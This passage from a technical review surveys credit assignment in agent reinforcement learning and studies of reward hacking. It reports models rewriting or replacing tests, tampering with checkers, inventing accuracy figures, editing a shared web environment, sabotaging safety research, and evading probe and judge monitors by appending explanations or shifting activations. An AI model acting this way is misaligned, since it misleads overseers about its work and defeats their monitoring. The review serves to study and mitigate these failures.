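Step-level credit is more precise than a single verdict on the attempt but noisier, because it rests on fewer comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes varying the mixture from turn to turn. The method, GACA, measures how surprising the agent's own response was, using the average negative log-probability per token, and divides it by the average over the attempt. With *c* for this score, the advantage is

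$$A=(1-\lambda)A^{E}+\lambda A^{S},\qquad \lambda=\min(0.5+0.25\,c,\ 1)$$

*A*<sup>E</sup> is the credit for the whole attempt, much as in GRPO, and *A*<sup>S</sup> is the step-level credit from GiGPO. If selecting 8 GB was twice as surprising as the average turn, λ is 1 and that click gets the full step-level penalty of −1.00. If the purchase that followed scored 0.4, λ is 0.6 and the purchase gets 0.4 × (−0.58) = −0.23.

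The reasoning is that an agent that wavers between actions is probably at a point where the choice matters. A check on a trained ALFWorld agent gives this some support. At the higher-scoring of two turns from the same attempt, two fresh responses led to different actions 18% of the time, compared with 10% at the lower-scoring turn. But an agent can also make an important mistake consistently. If it had a firm habit of clicking 8 GB, its responses would rarely disagree at that turn, and GACA would then give the step-level penalty for the mistake less weight.

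### How large the gains are

All of these methods report large gains over GRPO. The next table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 or 67.4 | 72.8 or 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
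| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

The GRPO row comes from the original GiGPO experiments, and the later papers copied it without rerunning GRPO. They quote two sets of WebShop scores for GiGPO, probably from two variants of the method. Tan and colleagues averaged HCAPO's results over three seeds. HCAPO leads GiGPO on ALFWorld by 0.3 and 0.6 points, well within the variation between seeds. An optional version of HCAPO that smooths credit over neighboring turns reached 96.9% with the larger model.

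GACA's scores look far better, but they come from a single trained model of each size, tested three times on ALFWorld. The smaller ALFWorld model was evaluated every five updates during a 300-update run, and its reported score is the best of those evaluations, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. At update 150, the model had reached 92.2%.

GACA's own controls on ALFWorld are the most informative results. With only the credit for the whole attempt, which is essentially GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 85.9% in GACA's setup, compared with 72.8% for GRPO in the table. So about 13 of the 24 points between GRPO and GACA in the table seem to come from other differences in training and selection. A fixed half-and-half mixture of whole-attempt and turn-level credit reached 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture added 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. Shuffling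 the scores among the turns of each attempt lowered the result to 88.5%, so which turns get the finer credit appears to matter.

On search tasks, Tao and colleagues ran the baselines themselves with the same data and tools. TRACE raised BrowseComp-Plus scores from 30.0% to 35.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 36.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. On GAIA, their scores rose from 38.8% to 44.6% and from 45.6% to 52.0%, respectively. Tao and colleagues warn that their controlled ablations are single training runs. Noise is visible in their XBench-DeepSearch results, where the larger model scored 37% after GRPO and the smaller one scored 44%.

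Few studies in this area repeat their training runs. Zhang audited 42 papers in full and found evidence of repeated training in only nine of the 27 that dealt with agents or several cooperating models.

### Longer tasks

According to Zhang, researchers have tested credit assignment on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, whereas software agents often need 50 to 100 or more. The range is growing, as TRACE allowed up to 60 tool calls in training. However, several things change as attempts get longer.

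In longer attempts, a single reward has to cover more turns. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. The survey also cautions that no fixed multiplier holds in general, because the noise depends on how the turns are related. One known symptom of the weak signal is the "echo trap", in which agents trained on whole-attempt rewards start repeating the same action.

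Finer credit also gets harder to estimate, because there are more turns to score and the benefit of an action may appear much later. A note that the agent saves at turn 5 may matter only at turn 25, far outside TRACE's window of three calls. Long tasks also involve more hidden state, such as files the agent never listed. Zhang shows that if something hidden determines both the agent's choice and the result, the text of the attempts may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Branch rollouts could settle that, but they take much more compute. Zhang conjectures that the best methods will assign credit first to parts of a plan and then to turns within them. Most existing versions have only two levels.

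A newer method has the agent itself point out the important turns. In Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, the agent summarizes its work whenever the text gets too long, and each summary cites the earlier turns that supplied key evidence. In a successful attempt, the cited turns get extra credit. The method then compares similar turns across the group:

- If at least two successes and no failures cite a turn, its credit in the successes rises further.
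- If both successes and failures cite it, the extra credit disappears.
- If at least two failures and no successes cite it, its penalty in the failures can increase.

Self-Credit beat the strongest rival method on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

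The comparison across the group is also meant to discourage an agent rewarded for its citations from simply citing every turn, a risk that Yin and colleagues point out.

### When the agent learns to satisfy the scorer

Scoring each turn gives the agent something new to exploit, except in a few tasks where the developer can measure every turn exactly. *TL-GRPO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose the component values of electronic circuits, and a simulator measures each proposal. In other tasks, the score is an approximation. For example, if a method adds up the scores for single steps, an agent can pad its work with safe steps that score well. Zhang describes one remedy, which is to judge a state by its worst future step instead of the sum.

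Researchers usually cannot measure how far such an approximation has drifted from the truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where a program can compute the true score. Access rules allow or block a tool call based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the program can check them all and list every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision but would not if any were removed.

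The exact reward combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any such reason, and recall is the share of one complete reason that the model cited. The model gives a single explanation rather than acting over several turns, so the experiment is only an analogy for agents, but it tests what happens when training uses an imperfect scorer to reward a process.

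Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with group-relative advantages. They repeated this with several degraded scorers while the exact one recorded the true quality, which started at 0.731:

| Scorer used in training | What it rewards | Its own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Precision and recall | Same as true score | 0.838 and 0.905 (two seeds) |
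| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | Covering a complete reason | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall scorers by citing extra features, which can never lower either score. The average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 with the sufficiency scorer and from 6.1 to 7.4 with the recall scorer. In one late explanation, the model cited eight features, although three settled the decision. If only those three were relevant, the explanation would get full marks from the sufficiency scorer but a true score of 0.55, which combines precision of 3/8 and recall of 1. A second seed with the sufficiency scorer ended even lower, at 0.639.

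The outcome-only run failed for another reason. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same reward, which made their advantages zero. The model received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. This was a single seed, but a repeat run in different software skipped 113 of 150 steps. Checking only the outcome gave the model nothing to exploit in the explanations, but no reason to improve them either.

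An imperfect scorer can still be useful. In one run, a language model picked out the cited features for the scorer, and the true score reached 0.865, about the same as the exact scorer's average of 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a scorer's errors matter when they change how it ranks explanations. Before training, they wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each scorer ranked the worse of two above the better. The outcome-only scorer did so 50% of the time, which is chance level, compared with 21% for the sufficiency scorer and 13% for the recall scorer. At the same rate of ranking errors, scorers that were too generous did more harm than scorers that were too strict.

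The size of the damage varied widely. In ten repetitions with other models and software, training on the sufficiency scorer always ended below training on the exact scorer, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.22. Three of the ten gaps were within two standard errors of zero.

Developers of web agents have no exact scorer to compare against, but they could run a rough version of the ranking test on turns whose value they have estimated with repeated branch rollouts. The sample should include deliberately padded attempts, such as one that repeats a search or cites every page it opened. If their scorer ranks these above concise attempts, training will probably teach the agent to pad, much as lenient grading seems to have spread malformed tool calls in MACO-RL.

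## Do agents learn the exploits that training rewards?

Repairing environments and screening successes take a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if an agent that earns reward with an exploit becomes more likely to use exploits later. With online reinforcement learning, it usually does. There is less evidence for imitation learning, and no known study tests this directly in agents trained on preference pairs. Exploits seen during training, like the copied solutions in *MACO-RL*, don't show that reward made exploits more likely, because the agent might have copied just as often without it. Testing this requires comparing the agent with one that had similar training but little or nothing to exploit.

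### Training with and without exploitable tasks

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) made such a comparison with online reinforcement learning in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained three copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow different versions of a written constitution with five rules, one of which forbids gaming an evaluation. They studied exploits in two of these models. One was trained on a version in which the rules apply only because the constitution assigns them ("assigned rules"), and the other on a version that justifies the rules by appeal to American interests ("value-grounded rules").

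Khursheed and colleagues then trained both models for 50 steps on coding tasks that an agent could exploit. In some tasks, for example, the agent had to rewrite part of a software library while the forbidden original was still installed, and in others it could edit the tests that graded it. As a control, they trained the same two starting models for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where the training software restored the tests before grading, so editing them earned nothing.

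The final test used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that alters the tests of coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. The prompt tells the agent to stop and report flawed tests. No correct solution can pass, so every pass counts as an exploit. The benchmark has two sets of tasks, one made from the short programming problems of LiveCodeBench and one from SWE-bench:

| Model and test set | Exploits after exploitable tasks | Exploits after ordinary bug fixing |
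|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules, LiveCodeBench | 52% | 0.5% |
| Value-grounded rules, LiveCodeBench | 13% | 6.4% |
| Both models, SWE-bench | About 15% | Below the rate before training |

The 15% is calculated from the 428 exploits the two models produced on this set, over five training runs with 576 test tasks per run.

Chance does not plausibly explain the result for the model with assigned rules, since 0.5% is one task out of 204. Both kinds of training rewarded only outcomes, so this result is the main evidence that agents learn exploits from exploitable environments rather than from outcome rewards alone. The value-grounded model's results support this much less clearly. It exploited more tasks after ordinary training than before. The count was 13 of the 204 tasks after ordinary training and about 27 on average after training on exploitable tasks.

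Khursheed and colleagues ran the control only once per model. Its tasks were also all bug fixes, so they differed from the exploitable tasks in more than their checkers. A cleaner control would use the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The original gpt-oss-20b, which had no constitution, went from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench set after training on exploitable tasks, but there was no ordinary training run to compare this with.

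Khursheed and colleagues also tested the models on School of Reward Hacks, a set of 1,073 mostly non-coding requests that state an easily gamed measure of quality, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful". Even training on ordinary bug fixing raised the assigned-rules model's rate of gaming these requests from 23% to 30%. After training on exploitable tasks, the two models with constitutions gamed them only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did. The rule against gaming evaluations therefore kept some of its effect outside coding, even though it had not stopped the models from learning exploits in code.

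Training on exploitable tasks can teach real skills as well as exploits. After this training, the models solved more of the unaltered LiveCodeBench problems but fewer of the unaltered SWE-bench ones. A developer who tracked only the LiveCodeBench score would have seen the agent improving.

### A few exploits among the demonstrations

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation with online reinforcement learning on a task where a program can identify every exploit. The model gets a set of numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once to reach the target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model can edit both the file that holds the numbers and target and the separate file that holds the test, so it can also pass by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test to always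 pass.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with online reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to exploit the test, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. A faulty checker therefore doesn't always lead to exploits, at least within one training run.

Before the online stage, models then imitated 15,599 demonstrations by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. All the demonstrations had passed the test, but about 1.2% had done so through an exploit. After imitation alone, the models hardly ever used exploits. During online training, several models that had previously avoided exploits began to use them within 100 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually exploited the test on 96% of problems. Testing the Qwen model after imitation would not have revealed this danger. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero throughout.

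The kind of exploit suggests that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned it from the demonstrations. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes tampered with the test, and the Qwen model did the same in almost all of its exploits. A smaller Qwen model that found its exploit without demonstrations always changed the target instead.

To test whether the number of exploits mattered, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Models generally began exploiting earlier when the set contained more exploits, and two of three models also had a lower final exploit rate with 5% than with the larger shares. But the experiment had no set without exploits, so it doesn't show how safe clean demonstrations would have been. Clean demonstrations might even protect a model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an exploit rate of about 60%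 with online training alone. What appears to be the same model leveled off at about 19% after imitating the set with 5% exploits, perhaps because the other 95% taught it to solve the problems.

Some evidence also comes from imitation without an online stage. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on examples of exploits. When not asked to look for exploits, the GPT-OSS models still used them in about 25% of cases, but the Qwen models in fewer than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, although a few types of exploit appeared only after fine-tuning.

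### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out mathematically how a few exploits can take over during online training. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and also some exploits. Let *p* be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of those accepted answers that are exploits. The share of all answers that are correct is then

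$$c=p(1-q)$$

Nothing prevents *p* and *q* from rising together. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers at first, and a tenth of those are exploits, so 45% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 60% and the exploited share to 20%, correctness still improves, to 48%. If the exploited share rises to 40% instead, correctness falls to 36%, although the reward has gone up by just as much. With a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness falls whenever

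$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards exploits, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues also derived when the exploited share grows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

Each *s* is the direction in which the model's weights must move to make exploits (*H*), correct answers (*G*) or rejected answers (*N*) more likely. The first term in the brackets, called leakage, can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with *q* because exploits contribute to the reward signal in proportion to how often they occur.

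In the simplest case, a model chooses between one correct answer, one exploit and one wrong answer, with a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2*q*, so the exploited share grows only if exploits make up more than half of the accepted answers. If the model uses the exploit 60% of the time and answers correctly 10% of the time, further training raises the reward but lowers correctness. One round of exact imitation would not change the exploited share, because it reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions.

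By that rule, the rare exploits in *Countdown-Code* should have disappeared. The rule probably fails here because a language model uses the same weights for every task. Rewriting the test works on every problem, while each problem needs its own correct expression. Rewarding the exploit on one problem therefore makes it more likely on all the others. Exploits can also make up most of the accepted answers on the hardest problems, even if they are rare overall.

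In simulations, the effect of training on correctness depended on the initial share of accepted answers that were exploits. At 10%, correctness improved. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%, it fell from the start.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules, and a checker graded only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could exploit the checker by copying the hint. They first trained the model to imitate a mix of correct, exploiting and wrong answers, then trained it with GRPO. By the end, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint made the exploit unusually easy, and the model gave single answers instead of acting over many turns, so the experiment doesn't show how large this gap typically is.

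The records of a training run contain the answers and the checker's verdicts, and they would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. No analysis of those records alone can reliably detect exploits, so developers need independent information about whether the answers are correct.

### A web agent that changed its own homepage

Evidence about web agents is much more anecdotal. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, trained small Llama and Qwen models on WorkArena's office tasks. The agents had full administrator rights. One task was to order hardware, which the agent was supposed to find through the company catalog. During long training, an agent instead edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form.

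The checker accepted this because it tested only for the right order. The edit was still in place when later attempts began, so other agents failed on the altered pages for reasons unrelated to their own behavior. Such side effects corrupt the training signal, because an agent can lose reward for something another agent did. Vattikonda and colleagues saw agents create and delete other page elements to save clicks, which also made the environment unstable.

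Vattikonda and colleagues do not state which agent edited its homepage, how often this happened, or whether it also happened before training. The agent's training method is therefore unclear too, because the Llama agents imitated a larger model and then trained with GRPO, while the Qwen agents used rejection-sampling fine-tuning in place of GRPO. The case shows that a web agent can find such a route and earn reward for it, but not that the reward made the behavior more common.

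### Comparing released models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests many more models, 13 from 2024 and 2025, but trains none of them. The models used ordinary software tools to do multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or building a prediction model. Each task had an honest solution, but the sandbox also contained shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers. Thaman counted a run as an exploit if its logs showed, for example, that the agent had read such a file, changed the grading code or invented an intermediate result.

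The most relevant comparison for training is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, used them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). In one task, R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions, found that it never loads the prediction model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

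The gap was similar in all four families of tasks, but V3's per-family rates don't fit the sample size the paper describes. They range from 0.4% to 0.8%, yet with 10 instances of six steps per family, a single exploit would be 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The rates must therefore include other runs or a weighting that the paper doesn't describe. R1-Zero's rate is far enough above zero that this discrepancy doesn't change the overall result.

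Even with perfect measurements, the comparison could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. The two models differ in all the training that followed their initial training. V3's imitation stage may have taught it to avoid exploits that the base model would have used. R1-Zero could then have a higher exploit rate even if its own training taught it no exploits. Testing the base model would help to separate these explanations. The comparison also does not show whether R1-Zero's training ever rewarded an exploit. If it did not, the higher rate must have another cause, such as a general tendency to put passing ahead of following instructions.

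OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. The exploit rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined reinforcement learning with other methods, used no exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same shortcuts, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%, and R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. A low rate on the standard tasks may therefore mean only that they were easy enough to solve honestly.

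### What this leaves open for preference pairs

None of these studies trained an agent on preference pairs, so their results may not apply to that method. In online training, an agent can discover an exploit and use it more often as it is rewarded. With stored pairs, the agent can learn an exploit only if one already appears among the preferred attempts, and the pairs don't change as the agent does.

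Methods that collect new attempts between rounds bring this feedback loop back, and its strength depends on how they choose the winners. In ETO, an exploit that earns full reward only ties with a fully successful expert trajectory, and ETO drops ties. Tajwar and colleagues pick the success with the fewest turns, which is riskier because exploits are often short.

Preference training may teach exploits. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that DPO, like reinforcement learning, pushes a model towards whatever an imperfect evaluator fails to penalize. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a more specific mechanism, in which DPO comes to rely on features that predict the winner of a pair but are unrelated to quality. It cites an analysis by Moya and others that traces this partly to features being more common among winners. Opening a forged confirmation page would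 be such a feature if it happened in a fifth of the winning laptop purchases and in none of the losing ones.

The closest experimental work is on reasoning models rather than agents. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies models trained with DPO and then online. It reports that conservative DPO, which uses a large β to keep the model close to the reference, made reward hacking worse in the online stage. Keeping the model close to its starting point during preference training may therefore offer little protection against reward hacking if online training follows.

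A researcher could test this directly by building preference pairs from *Countdown-Code* and varying the share of exploits among the winners from zero upwards, while keeping the number of pairs fixed. They should measure the exploit rate again after a later online stage, because the effect of imitation became visible only then.

### From exploits to wider misbehavior

An agent that learns to forge confirmation pages might also become less trustworthy in other ways. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad habit to many others emergent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in a model trained with online reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

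In the experiment, the model first read about the exploits, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents (articles and blog posts invented for training). It then trained on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, which were vulnerable to those exploits. After it had learned to use them, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, although none of this had earned it a reward.

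Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because they have neither the model's weights nor the environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and online reinforcement learning. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them in most settings, but wider misbehavior was inconsistent. In the most affected runs, the average rate of misbehavior across six tests was 4.0% to 6.4%. When documents described the exploits instead, only the two Olmo models learned to use them, and their averages were 5.7% to 12.8%.

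Much of this came from a single test, in which the model can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm will expand the model's role. In the run that averaged 12.8%, the model did this 65% of the time, which accounts for about five sixths of the average. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed hardly any increase after learning exploits from its prompt.

Another objection is that the synthetic documents may themselves cause some of the misbehavior. Anthropic had reported that the documents alone did not make its model misbehave, but in the reproduction they made two of the four models misbehave more before any reinforcement learning. Documents that discuss reward hacking at length may strengthen a link in the model between exploits and bad character, and the spread of misbehavior might partly depend on that link.

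*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found clearer support for Anthropic's result, without using documents. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. Their misbehavior on unrelated tests rose as they learned the exploits, but it did not rise in runs that never learned them. Models trained on a version of the environment with the loopholes closed also misbehaved less. Closing the loopholes is a better control than using different tasks, and each condition was run five times. But the setting was extreme, since an honest solution could not pass the tests and the prompt hinted at how to exploit them.

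They also found that the spread of misbehavior depends on how training presents the exploit. When the prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, models learned the exploits but did not misbehave more elsewhere than models that had never learned them. When models were given documents with a similar message before training, they spoke more favorably of reward hacking, yet misbehaved even more after learning to do it.

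Khursheed and colleagues saw much less spread. The share of seriously misaligned answers to general questions was at most 0.5% after every kind of training, including for the gpt-oss-20b model that had learned exploits without any preparatory documents. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to state things they believe to be false, the assigned-rules model lied in 18.6% of cases before training and 29.4% after training on exploitable tasks. Training on ordinary bug fixing, the control, raised the rate to 25.2%, so much of the increase may not come from the exploits. For the value-grounded model, the rate rose from 18.2% to 20.0% after exploitable tasks and to 22.7% after ordinary ones.

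## Keeping exploits out of the training update

An agent that earns reward with an exploit usually becomes more likely to use it again, so a developer needs a plan for exploits that get past the earlier checks. Suppose an attempt in the laptop shop ends on the forged confirmation page and passes. The developer can respond in several ways, each of which changes the probability of typing in that page's address differently:

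| Measure | Effect of the attempt on the update |
|---|---|
| Repair the checker | The attempt fails, so the action becomes less likely |
| Drop the attempt | None |
| Penalize the attempt | The action becomes less likely |
| Use it as the losing side of a pair | The action becomes less likely relative to those in an honest success |
| Permit the exploit in the training prompt | The action becomes more likely, but mainly when the prompt permits it |
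| Route the update (gradient routing) | The action becomes more likely, but mainly in a part of the model that the developer later deletes |

Repairing the checker also works against exploits that nobody has noticed, since a checker that reads the order database rejects every forged page. Dropping, penalizing, pairing and routing all depend on a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected exploits during training.

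Pairing works well in theory. If the four actions that the exploit shares with the sound success cancel out, training makes typing in the address less likely, and reading the specification and buying more likely. But if the monitor wrongly flags an honest purchase, that purchase becomes the loser in a preference pair. None of the experiments described below used preference pairs, so this option is the least tested.

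### Monitors in online training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda compared ways of using a monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode programming problems, about 20% of which it could solve at the start. The model gave a single answer without written reasoning, and earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3.0 for passing the tests. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model defined a function with that name, its version replaced the real tests.

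Nobody told the model about this loophole, but exploits took over in all ten unmonitored runs. Wong and colleagues counted a run as taken over when exploits outnumbered correct answers or the model's answers became useless.

They tried two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They had trained it on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged the answers. Before training, the probe caught 51% of exploits and the judge caught 67%. When either monitor flagged an answer, the model lost 3.0 points.

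Most runs still ended in exploits, because the model learned to evade the monitors. In runs with the judge, 29% of exploits came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. The share with printed test results that had labels such as "Example 1" rose from 5% to 21%. Both made the judge slightly more likely to miss an exploit. In runs with the probe, the model first found exploits that the probe had always missed, and later changed its internal activations so that the probe's scores fell.

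A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping correct verdicts at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors give the model no pattern to learn. A more capable judge also helped: GLM 5.1 was about as accurate as Qwen3 235B before training, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B.

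The rewards show why even a good monitor can fail on hard problems. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns on average

$$3.5-0.9\times3.0=0.8$$

An honest attempt at problems the model solves 35% of the time earns

$$0.5+0.35\times3.0-0.1\times3.0=1.25$$

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. At a solve rate of 20%, the honest attempt also earns only 0.8, so the model has no reason to prefer it. This fits another result from the study. On an easier set of problems, which the model solved 49% of the time at the start, exploits took over in only 60% of unmonitored runs.

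The order of the training problems also affects how soon exploits spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator that predicts when exploits will first make up half of a model's answers. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and tested it on eight training plans for a larger one, where it had a median error of 11.3%. Going from easy problems to hard ones brought exploits on sooner, as did sampling more answers per problem. With a better order for the same problems, they could train for 96.6% longer before exploits became dominant. Reordering only delays the exploits, but a developer who can't close every loophole could stop training before that point.

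### Penalties or screening

Wong and colleagues drop flagged answers from the update, which they call screening. A screened answer doesn't count toward the group's average reward, and its advantage is zero.

Screening gives the model less information about the monitor than a penalty does. Screening with the probe completely prevented the change in internal activations, although exploits that the probe had always missed still passed the screen. Screening with the judge did not help.

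Stronger penalties suppressed exploits better, but when the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that only printed "Hello, world!" The monitor had been flagging many honest attempts, so a useless answer that escaped the penalty could earn a higher reward than a serious attempt that was wrong and flagged.

Screening with a perfect monitor, which had access to the true label of every answer, removed every successful exploit from the update. Exploits still took over in four of the ten runs, which was the most surprising result.

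Training kept reinforcing the habit of replacing the tests because Wong and colleagues defined an exploit narrowly. An answer counted as an exploit only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. A correct answer that also replaced the tests therefore stayed in the update and earned the full reward. An answer that replaced the tests but failed its own version also stayed in, and it earned 0.5 if the code compiled, the same as a wrong answer that left the tests alone.

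Consider a group of 16 answers whose code all compiles. Eight are successful exploits, one is a correct answer that also replaced the tests, one is an honest correct answer, and six are honest but wrong. GRPO would give them these advantages:

| Answers | No action | Screening | Penalty of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful exploit (8) | +0.77 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Correct, tests replaced (1) | +0.77 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
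| Correct, tests left alone (1) | +0.77 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, tests left alone (6) | −1.29 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| **Average when tests replaced** | +0.77 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| **Average when tests left alone** | −1.00 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

Under screening, replacing the tests still has a better average advantage than leaving them alone. A wrong answer that left the tests alone gets a negative advantage, while a wrong answer that replaced them is dropped from the calculation, so screening by success leaves it uncorrected. With the penalty, leaving the tests alone has the better average advantage, but only slightly.

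In an earlier version of the experiment, with three runs of each kind, penalties from a perfect monitor kept exploits at about 0%, while screening let them rise to 0.9%. Screening can do much worse than that, as the later study showed with more and longer runs.

A developer who screens attempts should therefore look for any exploit the agent tried, whether or not it worked. In the laptop shop, the developer would drop an attempt in which the agent opens the forged confirmation page and then goes back to buy the laptop properly.

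Wong and colleagues applied a similar idea in two other environments. They made their monitors flag more answers, used easier problems, and either screened with the probe or used a more capable judge. In a medical chat environment, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved probe cut the rate of this behavior by 22.4 percentage points, to about that of a model trained without the loophole, while medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. In a test before training, the probe had flagged 48% of legitimate answers, so a monitor can be useful despite many false alarms.

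In the other environment, the model could earn reward by inventing facts in biographies. The improved judge cut this behavior by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of such answers in a test before training, but only about 30% of those the model produced during training.

### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers found that training on nothing but honest answers can also make a model exploit its tests more often. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with the test cases included in the prompt, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one. The experiment had four steps:

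1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if this requires special cases. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were exploits.
2. Sample ten answers per problem and keep an honest one where possible.
3. Remove any remaining exploits with a model judge, and look for others by hand. This left 146 examples.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples without the instruction from step 1.

The fine-tuned model exploited new problems of the same kind significantly more often than before. Fine-tuning on the same examples with the instruction left in place made exploits less common.

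Readers suspected that the reasoning before each answer was responsible. The researchers found that half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the wrong tests but then wrote a correct solution. One of the researchers replied that most of the reasoning was not so suspicious. Of ten examples drawn at random, two were as suspicious as those the researchers had highlighted, one was borderline, and seven looked innocent.

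Another objection was that filtering might favor problems that are hard to exploit, where a model may talk about an exploit without using it. The researchers answered that with ten samples per problem, they could often find an honest answer even where exploits were common. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it.

Readers also proposed training on the answers without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be informative but had not done it, so the reasoning probably plays a role, but this hasn't been proven. The same examples raised the exploit rate of GPT-4o but lowered it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started out with high rates. For those two models, training on honest answers probably mattered more than training on talk of exploits. With only 146 examples and one kind of task, it is hard to say how far the result extends. The researchers don't think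 this mechanism explains why leading models exploit their tests.

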